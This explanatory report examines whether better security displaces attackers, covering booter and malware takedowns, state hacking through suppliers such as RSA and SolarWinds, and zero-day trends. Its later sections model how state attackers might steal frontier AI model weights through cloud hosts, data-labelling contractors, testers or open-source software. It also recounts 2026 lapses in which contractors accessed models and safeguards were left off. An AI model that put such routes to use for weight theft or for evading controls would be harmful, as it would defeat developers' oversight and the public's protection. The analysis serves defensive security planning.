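One measure similar to a banner does allow a comparison between places. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements warning people who looked for denial-of-service attacks that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. The advertisements reached people in Britain wherever their victims were, so the pattern suggests some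 would-be attackers gave up. If a few chose foreign victims instead, their attacks would be too few to notice in the much larger worldwide total.

### When police remove the tools

In a takedown, police seize a criminal service's website or servers, but its potential victims remain as exposed as before. Anyone who still wants to attack them needs only a new supplier, so we should expect more crime to return after a takedown than after target hardening, which protects the victims.

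Vu and colleagues studied the largest operation so far against booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. A subscription can cost a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under a nearly identical name. In May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more domain names, belonging to 11 booters, all of which returned.

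The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks returned to its earlier level within about six weeks of the first wave of takedowns, after an initial fall of 20–40%, depending on the source. The second wave had no clear effect. Vu and colleagues found this pattern in four separate datasets, including two networks of honeypots and the booters' own published totals. The first fall may not have been entirely due to the police. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

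Attacks recovered even though the revived sites got few visits, partly because small new booters took over. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves but grew no faster than before. Visits are also a poor measure of attacks, because a customer's software can order attacks automatically. One customer's program was still sending requests to a seized booter months later.

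The police redirected the seized sites to a page run by Vu and colleagues, who could then see some of the customers looking for alternatives. About a quarter of the 653,107 addresses that reached the page had tried more than one seized site, so these customers evidently knew of other booters and were willing to try them. The researchers could not follow them to sites that the police had not seized, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from old customers and how much from new.

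This is close to what the hydraulic view predicts, and much closer than most results from street crime. Customers wanted the same thing as before and could easily find a substitute online for a few dollars. Even so, 23 of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned, and at least one operator offered his source code for sale. Vu and colleagues also describe a separate study of criminal forums, in which some users said after police crackdowns that they had moved to other sites, while others said they had stopped or changed how they worked.

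Other criminal services have come back just as fast. The ransomware group LockBit resurfaced a week after an international police operation against it in 2024. When American authorities closed the drug market Silk Road in 2013, a successor opened in less than a month. Later markets adapted by making more use of encryption and of payment systems that no single operator controls, which made the next takedown harder.

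Malware takedowns have had more varied results. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations for a year, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week from October 2015. Police and security companies acted against each operation, or a close partner of it, in the first few months.

- Dridex stole banking details. Defenders redirected traffic meant for its control servers, but over the same two months its operators used more servers and spread more malware. Much of the growth was on servers in the United States and Britain, the countries leading the operation against it.
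- Dorkbot stole data and installed other malware. Its activity dropped briefly after police seized servers, then went on fluctuating as before. It had already been rotating between servers in different countries.
- Upatre delivered other malware, including one called Dyre. Its activity fell sharply after arrests in Moscow of people linked to Dyre. Five months later it moved from well-known email services to a large number of machine-generated Russian domain names.

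Ife and colleagues interpret the Upatre move as displacement and the Dridex surge partly as defiance, in which offenders offend more because they resent the intervention. Either reading could be right, but the study cannot establish that the takedowns caused the changes, because it had no comparison group of malware that police left alone. Dridex's operators may have been expanding anyway. Five months is also a long time for a gang to wait before replacing its servers.

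They cite a larger study of spam, in which Edwards and colleagues (2015) modelled how much spam came from individual internet providers before and after takedowns of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one criminal's control. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, much as with the booters, though the effects lasted longer when police seized equipment. Edwards and colleagues also found evidence that a takedown in one region could reduce spam in some other regions and increase it in others. Displacement and diffusion can evidently occur together online, as they do on the street.

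All of these studies found movement in the source of attacks. A spam gang that changes its internet provider may go on sending messages to the same addresses, and Upatre's new domain names don't show whose computers it infected next. Ife and colleagues could see servers and files but not the people behind them, so they could not have told whether a new gang had taken over from an old one.

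## How do state hackers respond to hardened targets?

State hackers change their methods when blocked, and they often reach a well-protected victim through one of its suppliers. It is much harder to show that they used the supplier because the victim had improved its security. No controlled study exists. A researcher would need to know whom a group tried to attack before and after a target became harder, including failed attempts, and only the group has that record. The evidence consists of case histories from governments, security companies and victims, and yearly counts of the software flaws that attackers exploited.

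Both kinds of evidence leave out attackers who gave up. If a ministry strengthens its network and a foreign agency decides not to attack it, nobody writes a report. The published cases therefore include many examples of displacement and almost none of deterrence, regardless of how common each actually is.

### Stealing from the lockmaker

In March 2011 hackers stole data from RSA, an American company whose SecurID tokens generate codes for logging in to protected networks. The hackers seem to have wanted RSA's customers more than RSA itself. RSA said in a letter that June that the most likely motive was to get information that could be used to target defence secrets, and confirmed that attackers had used the data against Lockheed Martin, the Pentagon's largest arms supplier, according to International Business Times' *Lockheed hack attack used stolen SecurID data*. Lockheed called the theft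 "a direct contributing factor" in the intrusion, according to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011).

Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin* gives Lockheed's account. After robbing RSA, the hackers broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers and then entered Lockheed's own network as an apparently legitimate user. Lockheed's security team noticed this user repeatedly trying to open things it had no permission to open, watched for a while and shut the hackers out before they took anything sensitive. One of Lockheed's directors admitted the team had almost missed them. Lockheed had a reason to play down its losses, but Cutter and Baldor (2011), in *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage*, report that the Department of Homeland Security also said no critical data was lost.

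The RSA theft is the clearest case of hardening changing the attackers' route. The stolen data was useful mainly for getting past a check that defence contractors had added to their logins. Without that check, a stolen password might have been enough, and the hackers would have had much less reason to steal from RSA.

There is no public evidence that the attackers had already tried and failed to breach Lockheed without the RSA data. Breaching RSA also offered a way into more than one company. eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* (2011) reported that executives at L-3, another defence contractor, believed attackers had used the RSA data against L-3 too, and that Northrop Grumman might have been a third victim.

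### One break-in, many clients

American prosecutors link the hacking group APT10 to China's Ministry of State Security and charged two alleged members in 2018. CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*, a case summary from a cyber defence research centre, notes that Britain, Australia and New Zealand also blamed China, which denied involvement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the group began breaking into technology companies and American government agencies in 2006, and entered more than 45 of them. From 2014 it also broke into managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems remotely, to reach their clients. It took intellectual property and confidential business data from these clients, which were in at least 12 countries and ranged from a global bank to a mining company.

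PwC UK's *Operation Cloud Hopper*, written with the defence company BAE Systems after PwC UK had helped some of the victims, suggests that APT10 expanded to suppliers without abandoning its well-known targets, although the dates alone look like displacement. The group was still attacking governments and defence contractors, and was emailing malicious files directly to Japanese organisations at the same time. According to PwC UK, APT10 chose service providers because they usually have direct access to their clients' networks, so one break-in could lead to thousands of others. The group's staff and resources also seem to have grown sharply in 2016, which would fit an expansion.

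Russia's foreign intelligence service chose a supplier with similar reach, SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for monitoring computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, dates the break-in to January 2019 at the earliest. The hackers did a dry run that October, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack* (2021), and later hid a way in for themselves inside a software update.

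About 18,000 organisations installed the update, but the hackers went further into only a small fraction of them. The Washington Times (2021) reported that these were nine federal agencies and 100 companies. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, puts the number at more than 200 organisations, including some in Europe. He says the hackers copied large amounts of information, though most of its content remains secret. CyberScoop reported that they searched for particular keywords, which suggested to FireEye, an American security company that was among the victims, that they had specific intelligence goals.

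FireEye was also the company that caught the hackers. In November 2020 it looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Tracing the intrusion back to SolarWinds took thousands of hours, according to The Record.

Some of the final victims, such as the Pentagon, presumably had strong defences, and the hackers may have gone through SolarWinds because a direct attack was too difficult. But nobody has published evidence of failed direct attempts, and the SolarWinds update also gave the hackers access to thousands of organisations with ordinary defences. Roll Call mentions that the hackers had another route to victims but doesn't identify it.

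The latest case is the one in which a source most explicitly describes a change. Microsoft (2025) reported a "shift in tactics" by Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, towards common IT products and the companies that supply them. Microsoft had tracked the group since 2020, and from late 2024 saw it steal credentials from companies that manage access, cloud applications or data for others, and use those credentials to enter the customers' systems. Most of these customers were state and local governments or IT companies. The hackers looked for material on American government policy and law enforcement investigations, among other things.

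Microsoft does not say why Silk Typhoon shifted to suppliers, and the group may have added this method to its existing ones rather than replaced them. In January 2025 it was still breaking in directly through remote-access equipment, using a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. It had used other zero-days in 2021 and 2024. Local governments are also rarely among the best-protected targets, so their security is unlikely to be the reason the group targeted their suppliers.

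### A stolen key and a quick change of method

In May and June 2023 another Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. It had a stolen Microsoft key that let it pose as the owner of almost any mailbox on the company's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and private experts, found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

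Shortly before the US secretary of state was due to visit China, the hackers' targets included officials who dealt with the country, such as the commerce secretary and the ambassador in Beijing. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for extra activity logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Few of the other victims had those logs.

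Since nobody knows how the group got the key, we cannot tell whether it targeted Microsoft because the mailboxes were hard to enter in other ways. But Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and almost immediately saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes through phishing, or tricking people into giving access. The group also tried and failed to make the old method work again.

This case is the most direct evidence of tactical displacement, because investigators saw the same attackers pursue the same targets by a new method as soon as the old one stopped working. The hackers switched from using a supplier's key to attacking the victims directly, which is the reverse of the shift people usually worry about. But they lost the key mid-operation, with a deadline approaching. A group that meets strong security before it has invested anything may give up more easily.

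Storm-0558's history is also evidence against seeing the key theft as a reaction to recent security improvements. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to the 2009 break-ins at Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 RSA theft. The 2009 attackers had looked for login code and for the places where companies kept their keys. If this is the same group, it has specialised in attacking login systems for more than a decade.

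### Fewer browser flaws, more flaws in business equipment

A few cases cannot show whether attackers in general are moving, but Google's yearly counts of zero-days cover many more attacks. The 2023 and 2024 figures in the table come from Google's 2024 report, as summarised in Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google*. The 2025 figures come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

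| Zero-days that attackers exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 98 | 75 | 90 |
| Browsers | 17 | 11 | Under 9 |
| Phones | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Business software and equipment | About 36 (37%) | 33 (44%) | 43 (48%) |

Google revises these counts as it learns of more cases. It first reported 97 for 2023, in Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024), and now gives 100. For 2024 it has raised the total to 78 and the number in business products to 36.

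According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google said in its 2024 report that browser and phone makers had made their products harder to exploit, and that attackers were turning to business products they expected to be less secure. Google makes the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, so it was partly assessing its own work.

The 2024 figures do not show attackers moving from browsers and phones to business products. Browsers and phones together had 14 fewer zero-days than in 2023, while business products had no more than before. Business products made up a larger share only because the total fell.

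The 2025 figures look more like displacement, since business products had seven more zero-days than in the revised 2024 count and browsers had fewer. But phones had six more, returning them to their 2023 share of 17%. Charrier and colleagues attribute this increase partly to attacks that needed three or more flaws to get into one phone. So the count of flaws can rise because phones have become harder to attack, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

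The counts also combine different kinds of attacker. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. The spyware companies concentrate on phones and browsers because their customers want to watch particular people. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups were in security products and other equipment at the edge of a network. A fall in phone and browser zero-days alongside a rise in those affecting edge equipment could therefore mean that spyware companies used fewer zero-days and espionage groups used more. Groups linked to China used at least 12, five and ten zero-days in the three years, but numbers that small are weak evidence of a trend.

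Better detection could explain some of the change. Breached.company's *Technical Brief*, a summary of Google's 2024 report, says that improved detection and more frequent disclosure have probably raised the totals since 2021. Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding, so the apparent fall in browser attacks may be partly due to attacks that nobody noticed. Most edge devices cannot run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers, so the count of 14 zero-days in them in 2025 is probably too low. But if defenders have started to examine these devices more closely, part of the rise comes from attacks they would previously have missed.

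Organisations also use more connected products now, which gives attackers more to exploit. Webb could compare vehicle thefts over time by dividing them by the number of registered vehicles. We have no similar figure for the number of products in use to set against Google's counts, so we don't know whether the risk to each product has risen.

Two other explanations concern why business products attract attackers. Many of their flaws are basic programming mistakes. SC Media's *Abuse of zero days dips last year, reports Google* also notes that these products can give an intruder wider access than a single phone or laptop would. Both features would attract attackers even if browsers had never improved, but they can't explain a rise by themselves because they were also present in earlier years. Something else must have changed, possibly the difficulty of attacking browsers, the amount of business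 equipment in use or the attention that defenders pay to it.

The long fall in browser zero-days is reasonable evidence that hardening worked on browsers. The evidence that the same attackers went on to exploit network equipment is much weaker. A smaller change fits displacement better, because attackers still targeted the same devices but moved to a neighbouring component. Browsers have a protective barrier that separates them from the rest of the device. Some earlier attacks used general flaws in that barrier, but in all the 2025 cases that Charrier and colleagues analysed, attackers got past it through the operating system or hardware underneath.

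### Pushed, attracted or simply busier

This record has three possible explanations. Hardening may have pushed state hackers towards suppliers. Hackers may have chosen suppliers because one break-in reaches many victims. Or states may attack targets both directly and through suppliers, in which case they have added a method without shifting away from the old one.

The first two explanations can both be true, because an attacker compares how much work each route takes. Suppose a direct attack takes ten weeks per victim, while breaking into the victims' common supplier takes 100 weeks, plus two more per victim. The supplier is then the quicker route only for an agency that wants at least 13 victims. If the victims improve their security so that a direct attack takes 30 weeks, the supplier becomes quicker for any agency that wants at least four of them.

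In this example, hardening leads an agency with eight intended victims to attack the supplier instead. An agency with 50 would have attacked the supplier anyway. Investigators who later found either agency in the supplier's network would see the same thing. An agency that wants only one victim, perhaps because it is after a particular secret and has no use for the supplier's other customers, still attacks that victim directly, because this takes 30 weeks and going through the supplier takes 102.

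RSA best supports the first explanation, because the stolen data was valuable for the protection it defeated. The second fits the service providers targeted by APT10, which had clients in ordinary industries such as packaging and mining, and the local governments targeted by Silk Typhoon. SolarWinds is consistent with either. The hackers used only about 1% of the access they gained, which suggests that they had particular victims in mind, but a supplier with 18,000 customers is useful even to a selective attacker who has not yet decided which ones to enter.

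The cases of APT10 and Silk Typhoon suggest that state hackers often did not shift from hardened targets to suppliers, since both groups continued to attack targets directly. Supplier attacks are also not new. The RSA theft happened in 2011, and PwC UK gives another example from the same year, at a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites. The growing number of reported supplier attacks may partly reflect larger hacking groups and more investigators looking for such attacks.

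Hardening could still have contributed in those two cases. A group might attack weak targets directly and use suppliers only to reach strong ones, so its direct attacks would continue even though hardened targets were diverting it to suppliers. To test this, investigators would need to record how hard each victim was to enter and which route the hackers took. Published reports seldom include enough about the victims to make that comparison.

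### What a detour costs

If better security does force a state attacker to take another route, the defender benefits even when the attacker eventually succeeds, partly because the attacker loses time. Nine months passed between the first break-in at SolarWinds and the dry run, and the hackers still had to wait for customers to install the compromised update. Secrets can become worthless during such a delay. A diplomat's emails about a visit to Beijing, for example, are most valuable before the visit, so an attacker who gets them three months late has largely failed.

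Getting around a defence can also use up tools that are hard to replace. Storm-0558's key could open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's service, but the group used it on relatively few. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft thinks the group was weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. Once the State Department noticed the intrusion, the group could no longer use the key on any target, including those it had not yet attacked. An attacker who needs three flaws to get into a phone has to find or buy all three, and may have to start again if the maker fixes one.

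Some groups may now be using one operation to get tools for the next. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which hackers linked to China broke into technology companies and stole intellectual property, possibly including source code, that could help them find new zero-days.

Going through a supplier also gives more people a chance to notice the attack. Suppose that each organisation an attacker enters has a 1% chance of discovering the intrusion, independently of the others. The chance that at least one discovers it is about 20% with 22 victims and about 87% with 200. Discovery by one can end access to all of them, as happened when the State Department exposed the theft of email from 21 other organisations and when FireEye exposed the SolarWinds operation. Entering fewer organisations lowers this risk, which may be one reason the SolarWinds hackers left most of the 18,000 organisations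 alone.

But the risk doesn't always increase, because each victim may be less likely to notice an intruder who arrives through a company it trusts. Lockheed's team nearly missed someone who looked like an ordinary user. APT10 sent stolen data out through the service providers, which helped it avoid the clients' own defences. Nevo says the SolarWinds hackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Attacking through a poorly monitored supplier could therefore be safer than attacking a watchful victim directly.

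Exposure can make later operations harder. After a 2013 FireEye report described malware that APT10 relied on, the group stopped using it and was less active for a time, but it later returned with better tools and on a larger scale. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's servers forced the group to use a less sophisticated network in 2023, which made the group easier to identify once the State Department had raised the alarm.

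Even a state has a limited number of skilled hackers. FireEye's chief executive told senators that the SolarWinds hackers would spend three hours on its network one day and return about a week later because they had 60 to 100 other organisations to work on, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*. According to Nevo, a person controlled each intrusion by hand. If better security doubled the work for each victim, the same team could handle only half as many. The hackers might still steal the hardened target's secrets, but then have no time to attack another organisation.

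Other organisations can also be harmed when hackers take an indirect route to a hardened target. More than 17,000 of those that installed the SolarWinds update were of no apparent interest to the hackers, but each now had a hidden way into its network and needed to find out whether anyone had used it. If the hackers chose that operation because a few government agencies had strong security, the displacement may have been malign, even though it took the Russian service nearly two years of work.

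## Would securing an AI lab send state attackers to its suppliers and cloud partners?

Securing a lab would probably send some state attackers to its suppliers, but only once the lab had become too hard for them to breach, and the leading labs are not yet that secure against a capable state. This would be tactical displacement, because the attackers would seek the same lab's secrets by a different route. Most suppliers hold no copy of the model weights, so an attacker who wants the weights has fewer alternative targets than the lab has partners. No study has measured this kind of displacement among AI labs, so the answer has to come from what each supplier holds and how state hackers have behaved in other industries.

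### How hard the labs are now

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five security levels for protecting model weights. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop a particular class of attacker. RAND described each class by the people, time and money it could put into one operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
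|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking units on a standard operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
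| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of what is public, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same state can appear in either of the last two rows. A lab needs SL4 to stop an intelligence agency that treats it as one target among many, and SL5 if the agency's government makes the lab a top priority. A lab that reaches SL4 may therefore face a much bigger attack by the same route, rather than one through a supplier.

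The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

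Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to the precision of the rating. An outside assessor cannot see most of the company's controls or most of its gaps, so the rating may be too low or too high. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it. There is much less doubt that it is below SL4, because Anthropic has more or less said so.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. It has an obvious reason to say that its competitors are no better, but another assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

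Anthropic's treatment of insiders is one reason to think it might fall slightly short of RAND's SL3, which covers insider threats. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its own standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A company can therefore meet the amended standard and still be open to an insider attack that SL3 should stop.

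AI labs already have some defenses. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls around its model weights, including a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. These controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but they may also be enough to turn away less capable governments.

A lab's position on the scale can also fall without any change in its defences. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that security researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into one of a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights. But if an AI model does part of the work, a small team may be able to carry out an attack that once needed a syndicate.

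Attackers have reason to switch to a lab's suppliers only when attacking the lab directly is the worse option. A top state agency can probably still attack OpenAI or Anthropic directly with a reasonable chance of success. If it goes through a supplier today, it is more likely to do so for the same reasons as in many earlier supplier attacks, such as reaching several victims at once or looking like an ordinary user. Displacement from hardened labs is therefore mostly a prediction about what will happen as they move towards SL4.

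### Who else holds the weights, or a way to them

Depending on which of a lab's partners they breach, attackers could get a model's weights, access to the model, credentials or know-how. The weights would let them run the model indefinitely on their own machines, without the developer's safeguards. Access to the model would last only until the developer closed the account. Credentials, such as passwords and keys, would let them into other systems. Know-how includes training methods, test results and plans.

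| Partner | What it has | What a break-in could yield |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Copies of the weights on the machines that run the model | Weights, access |
| Customers who run a model on their own site | A copy of that model's weights | Weights |
| Makers of chips and data-centre equipment | Usually no copy, but their products handle the weights | Know-how about the lab's hardware, possibly a path to the weights |
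| Data-labelling contractors | Accounts, training tasks and model answers | Access, credentials, know-how |
| Outside testers | Accounts, sometimes for unreleased models | Access, know-how about a model's weaknesses |
| Open-source software projects | No secrets of the lab's, but their code runs on its machines | Credentials, possibly a path to the weights |

Only the first two normally hold model weights. Cloud hosts matter most, because the leading labs train and run their models largely on other companies' computers. A host can encrypt the weights in storage, but they must be decrypted for ordinary chips to use them. An attacker with enough control over the host's machines might be able to reach the weights without entering the lab's offices or network.

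This exposure is growing whether or not the labs improve their own security. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. An attacker who wants one copy of the weights will look for the weakest site, so good average security across providers offers little reassurance.

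The new sites would attract attackers even if the lab's own defences stayed the same, so attacks on them could result from new opportunities as well as displacement. If a developer hardened its network in the same year that it added two cloud providers, and someone then stole the model weights from one of those providers, investigators would find it hard to tell which change had led to the theft.

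A smaller group of customers run a model on their own site. A government laboratory with a classified network, for example, may be unable to send questions to a company's servers and may want the model on that network instead. The customer's security then protects that copy. That security could be much better or much worse than the AI lab's, but the AI lab has less control over it and may not hear about a break-in for some time.

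Some protections work better for model weights than for other secrets. One control the blog post lists is a limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. If a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the file is one terabyte. Copying it at 10 megabits a second would take more than nine days, which gives defenders time to notice. A copy at a cloud host gets this protection only if the host applies a similar limit.

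A ten-page description of a training method would pass through the same connection in about a second. Far more people have know-how than have access to the weights, and they keep it in ordinary office systems. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The hacker targeted the lab itself, but a contractor's inbox may contain the same sort of information.

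Labs now have other compact secrets. According to Faisal, America's National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that wanted such a discovery would not need any weights and could look wherever a lab's staff or partners had written it down.

Labs pay data-labelling firms to find contractors who write sample answers and judge a model's responses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that roughly 50,000 people worked with Anthropic's models through such firms in the year to April 2026, and that only the firms had vetted them. A state could recruit one of these contractors or get one of its own agents hired. Few of the contractors would know much of value, but each had some access to a model.

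Outside testers are far fewer, but their access can be worth more to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with the normal safeguards removed. An intruder who took over a tester's account during such a test might get answers that a paying customer could not.

Attackers would target chip makers, equipment suppliers and open-source projects mostly as a way to reach a lab's secrets. Tampering with hardware before a lab installs it takes long preparation and is hard to aim at one buyer, so it probably suits only attackers in the top two levels of RAND's scale. Open-source software is an easier route because anyone can study it, small teams often maintain it, and thousands of organisations install updates without reading the code.

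### What happened at the suppliers in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. They included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody accessed any model weights or customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

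Those 90 minutes began only when Anthropic found out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted the company after the route had been open for several weeks. A state agency would have tried harder than the contractors to avoid notice, and anyone who knew about its access would have had little reason to tip off Anthropic.

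The same article describes a separate failure on the platforms these vendors used, where some of Anthropic's safeguards had been off for months. Anthropic wrote that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A developer is unlikely to secure a route that its own risk assessment omits, which makes an overlooked supplier a good target for a displaced attacker.

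Open-source software was the other weak point. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI models from many companies, in March 2026 and again in October. Programs like this handle customers' keys to AI models, so a compromise can expose the keys to many companies' accounts at once. A thief with such a key can use a model at somebody else's expense, but the key does not give him the model's weights.

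Nobody has shown that a state was behind any of these incidents, or that they were a response to better security at a lab. The contractors already had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's models, much as the Australian consultant already knew the systems of the department he defrauded. An attack on LiteLLM reaches everyone who installs the program, most of whom have no connection to a frontier lab. The incidents are evidence that suppliers can be soft targets, which is one of the conditions for displacement, but they don't show that displacement has begun.

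### When the supplier is the easier way in

An attacker whom a lab has shut out may try its suppliers instead. State hackers have attacked through suppliers since at least the RSA theft in 2011, so they already have the skills. A data-labelling firm that lets an attacker through may lose a contract, while the lab may lose the most valuable thing it owns, so the firm has too little reason to spend on security. The firm is like the hotel owner who ignores the attacks that his guards divert next door, except that the firm's weak security harms its own client.

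Breaching a supplier that doesn't hold the weights is only the first stage of a theft. After entering the lab through the supplier's connection, the attacker still has to reach the weights, and Lockheed's attackers failed at the equivalent step. Whether hardening a lab diverts attackers to its suppliers therefore depends on which part of the lab is hardened.

Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of breaking into a lab's network directly and, once inside, a 25% chance of reaching the weights, for an overall chance of 10%. He has a 20% chance of getting into the same network through a contractor and the same 25% chance of reaching the weights from there, so that route gives him a 5% chance overall. A cloud host holds its own copy of the weights, which he has a 3% chance of stealing.

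The lab could spend its money on securing the edge of its network, cutting the chance of a direct break-in to 10%. Or it could protect the weights from people already inside, cutting their chance of reaching the weights from 25% to 5%.

| Route to the weights | Now | Harder to enter the lab | Harder to reach the weights once inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Through a contractor | 5% | 5% | 1% |
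| From the cloud host's copy | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Best route | 10% | 5% | 3% |

In the first case, the attacker switches to the contractor, and his best chance of success halves. In the second, the route through the contractor also becomes much worse for him, so his best option is to attack the cloud host. Displacement occurs in both cases, but he is less likely to succeed than before. The lab would overestimate the improvement in its security if it looked only at the direct route, where his chance of success has fallen by at least three-quarters.

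In this example, further spending at the lab stops helping once the cloud host's copy is the easiest to steal. The attacker's best chance then stays at 3% even if the lab cuts the other two figures to almost nothing, so any further improvement has to come from the host.

### Are cloud companies softer or harder than the labs?

Nobody has published a comparison of the labs' security with that of their cloud hosts. The largest hosts are probably harder to break into, because they were serving governments, banks and defence contractors, and defending against state hackers, long before the labs existed in their present form. They also employ many more security specialists. If the host is harder to break into, a moderate improvement at the lab won't push attackers towards the host, because the lab will still be easier to steal from.

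Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, has a large security staff, but it didn't prevent the 2023 theft of government email, and a customer noticed the theft before Microsoft did. A cloud company may guard model weights more closely than email accounts, but the theft is a reason not to assume that a large cloud partner can keep state attackers out.

A large cloud host is also a more valuable target than any one lab, since it holds the secrets of thousands of organisations, possibly including several AI developers. Some state attackers will therefore try to break in whatever the labs do. If one of them succeeds and takes a model's weights along the way, the lab's hardening will have done little to cause the theft.

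Smaller providers are a greater worry. A lab short of computing power may rent it from a young, fast-growing company whose customers have never before been a priority for foreign intelligence. If the lab and its biggest host both blocked an attacker, the attacker would have a clear reason to try that company next.

A cloud company engineer who maintains the machines that run a model may be able to do as much harm as one of the lab's own staff. If Anthropic counts such engineers as insiders, its security standard does not cover the sophisticated ones. A state that found the lab's network too hard to break into could try to recruit a cloud company employee. The theft would then involve both perpetrator displacement and tactical displacement, as in the Rotterdam port case.

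### Does a secure lab have insecure suppliers?

One objection to the question is that a lab with a poorly secured supplier is not secure. As Faisal notes, RAND's scale covers every route, digital or physical, by which an attacker could take the weights. The requirements for its higher levels extend to suppliers. If a lab's own network could withstand an SL4 attacker but its cloud host could stop only criminals, the weights would be at SL3. On this view, an attack through the host means the lab never reached the level it was aiming for.

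Rosen's advice to the labs fits this reading. She said that better security would require them to isolate their systems from outside networks, strengthen controls over their supply chains and restrict what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models.

The objection holds for a developer that has reached SL4, because a standard state operation would then have no easy route to the weights, either directly or through a supplier. But labs get there in stages, probably starting with the changes they control. A lab can change its own access rules in weeks, but to change a cloud host's rules it has to negotiate with a company that may be much larger and has other customers to satisfy. We should expect displacement to be greatest during this interim period, when the lab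 is harder to attack than its suppliers.

The cost that Rosen mentions makes an uneven result more likely. A lab racing its competitors will be tempted to adopt the measures that slow it least, and cutting off a useful contractor or giving up a new data centre would slow it more than most. It might adopt 90% of the recommended controls but leave out the ones that stop attackers from getting in through its suppliers.

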